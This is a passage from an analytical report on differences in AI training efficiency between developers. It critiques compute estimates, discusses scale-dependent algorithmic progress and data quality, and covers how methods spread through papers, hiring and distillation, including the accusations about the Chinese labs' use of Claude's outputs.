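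Thompson (2026) explains that such figures are informed central guesses, and that "2 trillion" parameters means between 1 and 3 trillion. The guesses are based partly on benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro, which makes them circular in a regression that uses compute to explain MMLU-Pro scores. If a model scores well because of good methods, a guess based on its score will overstate its size, and the regression will then attribute its performance to scale.

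Thompson's best evidence for the method is that an estimate of 3 trillion parameters for xAI's Grok-3 later matched a figure from the company. However, the public *Models Table* page lists Grok-3 at only 928 billion. If the researchers used the lower number, they understated the model's compute and overstated xAI's efficiency on it by a factor of about three.

Evidence about OpenAI's chips suggests that GPT-4.5 used far less than the study's figure of 4×10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip ran at 40 percent of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total was between 1.2×10²⁶ and 5.7×10²⁶ FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP (a quarter of the study's figure) would need at least 200,000 of the roughly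 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the start of 2025.

Epoch AI's list of large models gives a still lower estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI inferred it from the model's benchmark scores by assuming that OpenAI was about as efficient as other developers with good models. This estimate is therefore circular too, though in a different way, and it is too low if GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient.

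If the regression's coefficients stay fixed, each tenfold cut in GPT-4.5's compute moves 0.79 log-odds from scale to the model's residual:

| Compute for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Basis | Contribution of compute | Contribution of the individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10²⁷ | Parameter and token estimates | +2.9 | −1.3 |
| 5.7×10²⁶ | Chips, high estimate | +2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.2×10²⁶ | Chips, low estimate | +1.7 | −0.2 |
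| 6.4×10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Compute remains the largest contributor in every row, but its share of the 2.5 log-odds falls from more than 100 percent to about 60 percent. These figures are approximate because a full re-estimate would also change the slope, probably making it steeper.

A likely reason for the gap is that the *Models Table* counts all of a model's parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for a given piece of text use compute. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, but only about 200 billion were active. lennxa's *GPT-4.5* roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 has 5 to 7 trillion parameters, with 600 billion active. Using 600 billion in the formula, with the same number of tokens, lowers the compute estimate to 4.4×10²⁶ FLOP, which is within the range estimated from the chips.

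The same problem affects DeepSeek, whose true numbers are public. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches a calculation from the total parameter count, but the active count gives 10^24.5, which is 18 times less. The study understates V3's efficiency by that factor, which could well be why DeepSeek ranks last. Correcting DeepSeek's figure alone might put it ahead of OpenAI, but OpenAI's models probably need a similar correction, and its size isn't public.

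Mertens and colleagues anticipated doubts about the estimates for closed models, so they repeated their analysis without those models, leaving 793. Compute was still the most important factor at the frontier. But with closed models removed, the best model of the last period is DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4.5, and the analysis uses the inflated compute figure for V3. They attributed 1.5 of the 1.8 log-odds difference between Llama 2's and V3's scores to compute. If V3's compute were calculated from active parameters, with the same slope, compute would contribute only about 0.5. The check also can't confirm OpenAI's efficiency, because the researchers estimated it from the closed models that the check removes.

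### What counts as efficiency

Mertens and colleagues define developer-specific technology broadly enough to include good datasets, engineering skill and "teacher models". If a company distills a large model into a small one, the regression counts only the small model's compute, so the company looks very efficient.

In one of the study's main examples, the researchers looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15 percent on MMLU-Pro. The first to pass was Google's Flan-UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP, and the smallest by the end was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. The researchers attribute about half of the gain to shared progress and half to Nvidia being more efficient than Google. However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down one of its own larger models and retraining the result with the larger model as teacher. For a model with 4 billion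 parameters, 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure evidently leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. The reduction is therefore real only for a developer that already has a large model.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a developer several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks, but notes that it may also tune models to particular benchmarks. OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. A regression on one benchmark can't distinguish such tuning from a general improvement. As a partial check, Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard math problems. Compute remained the main factor at the frontier, but the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5× to 11×, and the spread among models of the same developer rose from 41× to 186×. They take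 this as a sign that some developers had specifically targeted mathematics.

The study also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the researchers had no data on the compute used while answering. This leaves out what was probably the largest efficiency gain of the period. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the older kind. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, so the exclusion probably hides some of OpenAI's advantage. The researchers report that when they add back the ten reasoning models they had dropped, the variance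 shares don't change and frontier progress depends less on compute, though compute is still the largest factor.

### Other comparisons between developers

No later study seems to have repeated these estimates with better compute figures. A few scattered comparisons exist, and some contradict the ranking.

Epoch AI tested its method for inferring compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it already knew. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with 4.6 times its actual compute, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B like one with 1.9 times, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model like one with 0.7 times. If these ratios are read as efficiency estimates, DeepSeek is nearly seven times as efficient as Meta, whereas Mertens and colleagues found Meta twice as efficient as DeepSeek. Three models are not much evidence, but Epoch AI's comparison of DeepSeek and Meta is more believable because its compute figure for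 DeepSeek-V2 reflects active parameters.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took 4×10²⁵. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, so DeepSeek may have been up to ten times as efficient on those tasks. However, DeepSeek was working a few months later and knew that the approach worked. Epoch AI also considers xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 "probably" inefficient for their size, whereas the regression puts xAI slightly ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic in efficiency.

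*OckBench* (2025), which now includes models from 2026, compares how many tokens reasoning models generate to solve the same problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 83,600 tokens to reach 82.5 percent accuracy, GPT-5.4 used 3,200 to reach 82.0 percent, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 used 42,200 to reach 75 percent. OpenAI's model used far fewer tokens, but this measures efficiency in answering rather than training. DeepSeek's model also ran at its maximum effort setting while OpenAI's ran at medium, and small models use less compute per token than large ones.

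### Whether the differences grew

The regression by Mertens and colleagues does not measure whether a few laboratories have pulled ahead over time, because it holds each developer's effect constant for the whole two and a half years. If OpenAI was twice as efficient as Google in 2023 and eight times as efficient in 2025, the regression would give some average of the two. Mertens and colleagues say they had too few observations to let the effects vary. They note that the residuals would absorb any change, but three or fewer models per closed laboratory are too few to find a trend there.

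The period effects offer only weak, indirect evidence that developers stopped sharing. Shared progress reached 7.8× by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, and was 7.5× by the last, so all of the measured gain came early, as one would expect if sharing had stopped. But the standard errors on the two estimates are factors of about 1.7 and 1.5, so there could have been a good deal of progress in the last period. The overall figure also varies widely with the sample, falling to 2.2× in the regression on major developers and rising to 51× among their larger models. Mertens and colleagues found that using quarterly effects or smooth time trends hardly changed their estimates for individual developers, but those versions also hold each developer's efficiency constant.

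Even with better data on the closed laboratories, the sample would cover very little of the period in which the leading laboratories supposedly shared their methods. It starts in October 2022, five months before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4.

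## Do the largest gains go to whoever has the most compute?

Developers can gain unequally even from published methods, because some methods save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. Anyone could apply the Chinchilla correction, for example, but it did little for a university training small models, because the earlier scaling laws went badly wrong only in large runs. A company with a huge budget could use it to save most of the compute in its biggest run.

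The correction is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning its compute multiplier grows with the size of the training run, whereas a scale-independent innovation has roughly the same multiplier at every size. If most progress is scale-dependent, whoever has the most chips would still gain the most even if every innovation were published.

### The search for a 22,000-fold gain

The best evidence that much progress is scale-dependent comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT. They looked for the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

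They started with ablations, swapping one component of a modern model for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. In a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate reduced it by less than 5 percent. A better way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.4, and a change to how the network keeps its internal numbers in a stable range reduced it by a factor of almost 1.9.

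The gains also overlapped. When the researchers restored four older components at once, the Transformer became only 1.3 times less efficient, rather than the 3.4 times expected from testing each one separately. All the innovations they tested, including the Transformer itself, accounted for less than 10×. They estimated from other papers that innovations they had not tested, such as mixture-of-experts designs, added less than another 10×. The total was under 100×, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

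Next they repeated the comparison at different scales. Before the Transformer, the standard design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and fitted the same formula to each:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest falls as compute grows. In the latest version of the paper, it is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's multiplier therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.39, so it rises by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. In the original experiments, the multiplier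 was 6.3× at a loss of 5.3 and 26× at a loss of 4.4.

The other large scale-dependent gain came from the Chinchilla correction, which replaced OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, known as Kaplan scaling. The researchers didn't train models to measure this gain. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula was right and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule. The resulting multiplier is about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

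Combining all the gains and extrapolating to the largest models of 2023 gave a total gain of 6,930×. Scale-dependent innovations accounted for about 89 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide gains that multiply. The 22,000× figure is about three times larger. Better data is an obvious candidate to explain the difference, but co-author Fogelson has said that they do not claim it must be the explanation.

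A small developer would have seen much less of this progress. Using the paper's estimates for 2017 to 2025, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the efficiency gain at 21,400× for a developer whose compute grew with the frontier, but only 155× for one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Gundlach's team for yearly pretraining gains of 2.5× at frontier scale and 1.5× at small scale. Both are lower than the yearly rates implied by the 2017 to 2025 totals, but the ratio between them is similar.

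### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The exact totals are not very reliable. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the others at most 10¹⁸, while the headline result is for 10²³. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Today's frontier runs are at least a thousand times larger than 10²³ FLOP.

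Small errors in the exponents change the total a lot when extrapolating this far. The latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lowers the total for 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360×. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, the total would be 485×, and if it were 25 percent larger, the total would be 35,860×, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the experimental range. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs.

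The finding that Transformers gain more from scale is better supported than any of the totals. The paper cites an earlier study of speech models that also found a steeper exponent for Transformers. Scale dependence may be more common than the paper assumes, which treats mixture-of-experts designs as a constant gain of about 2×. Forethought cites two later analyses that estimate 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but in both analyses the gain grows with compute.

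Much less is known about post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce the successes, and small models often fail every time. But no one has cleanly measured how its multiplier changes with compute. Ho and colleagues describe a test that could use benchmark scores to measure how much capability rose at each of several fixed amounts of compute, but they left it to future work.

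### Methods that hurt small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and three colleagues at the University of Chicago divide innovations into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. To compare specific methods, they trained small copies of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They measured each method's effect with a multiplier, the number of steps the standard model needed to reach a given loss divided by the number the modified model needed. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

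| Innovation | Multiplier, 50M parameters | Multiplier, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each piece of text to the others, and sparse attention saves computation by considering only some of the earlier pieces. The two attention methods at the top of the table harmed the smaller model and had little net effect on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their distinction, but the support is fairly weak because neither method was reported to improve either model.

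The published multiplier for sparse attention also seems to be wrong. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the standard model, so its multiplier should be at least 1 under the study's definition. If the losses are correct, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful as the model grew, which is stronger evidence of scale dependence than the published multiplier.

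The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.5× to 1.8× when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued at larger sizes, the methods would help very little in a frontier run, and small developers would get most of the benefit. But two sizes can't establish a trend, and the researchers estimate that the full-size model needs about 600,000 steps to finish learning, twelve times as many as they ran.

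Gundlach and colleagues also collected estimates from published papers. In these estimates, the compute-dependent methods generally gave the largest efficiency gains: 20 to 50× for the Transformer, 7 to 11× for mixture of experts, and 5 to 7× for sparse attention. Layer normalization and rotary embeddings gave about 1.7× each. Most of the estimates come from the papers that introduced the methods, and the team found that such papers report significantly larger gains than later tests do.

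### What scale dependence does to a tenfold gap

An example with invented numbers shows how much this might matter. Suppose an innovation is worth nothing at 10²⁰ FLOP (a multiplier of 1) and 4× at 10²⁵, and that its multiplier grows as a power of compute:

multiplier = (C / 10²⁰)^γ

For the multiplier to reach 4 when C is 10⁵ times larger, γ must be log 4 / log 10⁵, or about 0.12. The multiplier at 10²⁴ FLOP is then 10^(4 × 0.12), or about 3. Suppose two developers, one with 10²⁴ FLOP and the other with 10²⁵, read about the innovation on the same day and both use it.

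| | Smaller developer | Larger developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Compute multiplier | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 3.0×10²⁴ | 4.0×10²⁵ | 13 |

The tenfold gap in compute has become a thirteenfold gap in effective compute. With the larger exponent of 0.39 from the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, the gap would be about 24-fold.

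However, the thirteenfold gap depends on measuring effective compute against the old method. The smaller developer has the new method too, so it can still match its rival by using ten times as much compute, the same multiple as before. But the extra compute now improves capability more. In the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute removes 14 percent of the reducible loss for an LSTM and 19 percent for a Transformer. A developer with fewer chips therefore falls further behind in capability.

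This is partly why *Two AI Metrics Diverged* concludes that scale-dependent progress would not change its main result, that developers with small budgets catch up in the long run.

The choice of baseline also affects the historical estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise relative to ordinary Transformers, for which the paper assumes a constant gain of 2×. Every serious developer now uses Transformers and knows about the Chinchilla correction, so the enormous gains from those two innovations can't explain why one current laboratory would be more efficient than another, unless the laboratories were compared against a method that neither uses.

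### Data that everyone can download, and data that they can't

Architecture may matter less than data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han collected one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because comparing loss would have been misleading when the training text varied. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0× gain in efficiency and newer recipes gave 3.7×. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year.

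All of that progress was available to everyone, since a student with a modest budget can download the 2025 collection and get the full 12× gain. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from scrapes of the whole internet, with a trained classifier picking out the most useful text.

The student may even gain more from better data than a large company would. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little room to store junk. They also think that small experiments understate the value of better recipes, since much research on models aims to keep very large runs from breaking down. Both effects would make recipes matter more, relative to data, at the frontier, where runs are at least ten million times larger than theirs.

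Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, provide some evidence for the first suspicion. They took 670 million tokens of raw web text and made five filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text once they had trained on it for long enough. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that a 240-trillion-token collection of web pages might be better left unfiltered when training uses about 10³⁰ FLOP or more. That is at least a thousand times more than current training runs use, so filtering should remain useful to leading developers for some time, though probably less and less.

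But the leading laboratories use more than public web pages. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including environments where models practice tasks during reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. If good public data can be worth 12×, private data could give its owner a large advantage, and competitors would gain little from reading a paper about it. DeepMind's collection of books may have been an early example. No public study seems to have measured the multiplier for the data that leading laboratories buy today.

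Private data also favors large developers because the same proportional cut in compute saves them more money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dataset costs $100 million and halves the compute needed to train a model. A company planning to spend $1 billion on training would save $500 million by using it, while one planning to spend $100 million would save only $50 million, less than the dataset costs. Only the larger company ends up with the dataset, even though the multiplier is 2 for both and so isn't scale-dependent in the technical sense. This advantage would be smaller if the seller offered the data cheaply to several laboratories, or if followers could obtain similar data by distilling the leader's models.

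### The cost of finding out what works

Compute also helps developers discover better methods. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they went public, and Epoch AI found that final training runs were also a minority of R&D compute at both.

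Large experiments matter because small ones can be misleading. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments can also lead developers to reject innovations that would help at larger scales. The hypothetical innovation in the table above has no benefit at 10²⁰ FLOP, so a developer that tested it only at that scale would discard it, but it would show a gain of 1.7× at 10²² FLOP and 3× at 10²⁴. Similarly, a developer that tested sparse attention only on Sanderson's smaller model would have had good reason to abandon it.

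If a company has 10²⁶ FLOP for research and uses 90 percent of it on experiments, it can run 90 tests of 10²⁴ FLOP each. A company with 10²⁵ FLOP that spends the same share can run nine. Forethought adds that each large test is also more likely to succeed, because a scale-dependent method beats a well-tuned older one by a wider margin in bigger runs. Researchers with enough compute therefore need less skill to notice a good idea. Forethought gives the example that even a badly built Transformer would now easily outperform an LSTM.

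Developers' compute budgets differ widely. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though much of that compute serves customers. Small developers can avoid some experiments by copying published results, but the savings appear limited. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

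### Why a shortage of chips might help

Developers with little compute do have one advantage, a stronger incentive to save it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past innovations may have favored large runs because the industry expected compute to keep growing. Researchers outside university laboratories had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, they might find many such methods. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, the record of scale-dependent innovation partly reflects what researchers chose to look for, and is a poor guide to what a developer short of chips can achieve.

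DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model cheaply, is the usual example. Its chief executive has said that the company's problem was the American bans on shipping advanced chips, never money. Besides V3's memory-saving attention method, the company developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same question. This saves the compute needed to train a separate model to estimate how good an answer is.

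But a developer can be short of chips by OpenAI's standards and still have a great deal of compute. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, millions of times more than any of Sanderson's or Gundlach's experiments. Josephson observes that V3's most important innovations work best at scale, so they would have been much less useful to a developer with very little compute.

DeepSeek also published its efficiency techniques. Epoch AI points out that companies with many chips can copy those with few, especially when the smaller company releases its models openly. If the savings from DeepSeek's techniques grow with scale, a larger competitor that adopts them will gain more than DeepSeek did.

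## How do methods pass from one developer to another?

Developers learn from one another's papers and open models, hire one another's researchers, and infer a rival's methods from its announced results. They can also train on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation, without learning the methods behind it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Anson Ho (April 2026), considers whether these channels could let a company compete with rivals that have ten times its compute. A channel narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. Ho thinks distillation is the most promising channel for followers, but that it probably isn't enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

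### Papers and open models

A paper describes a method and usually gives some evidence that it works. An open model, whose weights anyone can download, reveals the exact design and lets other developers build on the model without paying for pretraining. Neither usually comes with all the data used to train the model.

Everyone gets access on the day of release, but using a new method takes longer. Ho points out that even a company that immediately understood a rival's innovation would have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the rival kept improving.

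Because the leading American laboratories now publish so little, published methods mostly pass from followers to everyone else, including the leaders. How much followers release depends on business decisions that companies often reverse. According to Epoch AI, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models when it released ERNIE 4.5, and cited DeepSeek as a motivation. Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024, but the company later began backing away from them.

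### Researchers who change jobs

Researchers who move to a new company bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. They can use it as soon as they arrive. For example, some have gone from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a smaller French company.

But the leaders can pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the leaders still pay about twice as much after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and many academics move from universities with little compute to companies with a lot of it. Hiring therefore probably helps leaders at least as much as followers.

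Job changes and gossip may also help the leading developers keep up with one another. Several of them are in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Ho notes that knowledge spreads between firms in the same region as well as the same industry. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore stay close to each other in efficiency while developers elsewhere fall behind.

Economists have tried to measure such spillovers in other industries. In one study that Ho cites, a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology increased research spending by 10 percent. Ho doubts that an effect this large could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Market value is a poor proxy for training efficiency, though, so the study is only weak evidence about AI.

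### Working from a rival's results

Sometimes the most useful thing a developer can learn from a rival is that something is possible. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realize they can do it too and put much more effort into it.

Reasoning models are the main example of a method passing between developers. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how to train such a model. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, and other developers followed within months. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after the announcement, but this is hearsay. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real delay longer.

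Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth as much training compute as o1, but this ratio mostly compares the two base models. It is weak evidence of how much compute DeepSeek needed to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning method. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training, so it is mostly a guess about GPT-4o's pretraining. Similarly, about 3×10²⁴ of the 4×10²⁴ FLOP estimated for R1 went into its base model, DeepSeek-V3.

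DeepSeek may also have had access to more than OpenAI's public results. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a clearer example. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not the details of its architecture or its training innovations. On proteins from the contest that had made AlphaFold 2 famous, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on average and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train (1.4×10²¹ FLOP against 3×10²¹), but guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still more efficient because its results were better. DeepMind published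 its full method on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, so the academics had recovered much of the capability without it.

Announcements help followers more than the leader, since a developer learns nothing new from its own. But the followers with the most compute can test the most guesses about what the leader did, so another leading laboratory is likely to catch up first. Smaller developers still have to do much of the research themselves.

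### What distillation transfers

Distillation gives a developer a capability without the method that produced it. In the original technique, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next piece of text. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so outsiders train on the text that the teacher writes instead.

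That text has several uses. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can have the student imitate the teacher's answers or its step-by-step reasoning. The developer can also have the teacher clean other training data or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

A fairly small amount of text can have a large effect. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models using 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, whereas V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (a broader set of math problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions):

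| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1's scores but uses almost as much compute per token. The 14-billion-parameter student uses 2.6 times less compute per token than R1 and scored 3 points lower on MATH, 10 points lower on AIME and 12 points lower on GPQA. The smallest student uses 25 times less than R1 and scored only 13 points lower on MATH, but 38 points lower on GPQA and 51 points lower on AIME.

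The estimated savings vary just as much. To reach a given score, the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Ho therefore looks for evidence on a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

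Ho tentatively guesses from this that distillation makes developers several times more efficient, though not ten times. The evidence is thin because one comparison counts tokens, the other counts parameters, and neither measures compute directly. Still, even a fourfold gain would shrink a follower's tenfold efficiency gap to 2.5×.

Some skills can pass between models without training. Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026), in *Artifact Distillation*, had Claude Opus 4.5 solve practice problems and write down its procedures for a weaker model to consult. With these notes, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B improved its combined score on four kinds of task from 0.730 to 0.800. The tasks were narrow, so the result doesn't show that written notes could pass on general ability.

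### The limits of copying outputs

Experiments with small student models show that distillation works much better for some skills than others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on worked solutions from commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on questions and final answers alone gave only 3 percent. On the harder MATH problems, worked solutions gave 12 to 16 percent and final answers alone gave 11 percent. The near-zero starting score on GSM8K's easy problems suggests that the student partly learned how to set out an answer, so the MATH results are probably a better guide to how much new ability it gained.

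When researchers distilled Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama into an 8-billion-parameter version, adding more data for a single skill brought smaller and smaller gains and made the smaller model worse at some other tasks (*ReAD*, 2026).

Reinforcement learning limits what followers can copy. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who writes Interconnects, explains that a model has to learn from its own attempts at a task rather than another model's, and that generating those attempts takes most of the compute. A follower therefore needs its own chips, practice environments and engineers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the capabilities of a model trained on another model's outputs depend partly on how much compute is available to train it.

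Leaders use distillation too. According to Interconnects, they keep some models private and use them to generate training data, so they may be distilling from stronger models than any a follower can buy access to. Lambert thinks one Claude Sonnet model overtook the larger Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. Ho has also heard a rumor that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models. Followers probably still benefit more, because they can learn from models better than any they own.

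### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. The token estimates in the table use Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Main targets |
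|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding and tool use |

Lambert thinks that the MiniMax and Moonshot data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. DeepSeek's share is 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, which is not much smaller than the dataset it used to distill R1 into Qwen, so the token count alone doesn't show that the effect would be negligible. Better reasons to expect a small effect are that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, so it had less to gain, and that some of its questions were about avoiding politically sensitive answers.

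Chinese researchers have described some distillation openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

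When American officials complained about distillation in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. According to an American official quoted by AsiaOne, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Anthropic also calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method when developers apply it to their own models. The dispute is about who has permission to distill a model and how much of developers' progress distillation explains.

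The American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic attributes these developers' progress to distillation "in significant part", while Lambert doubts it is a crucial factor in their post-training.

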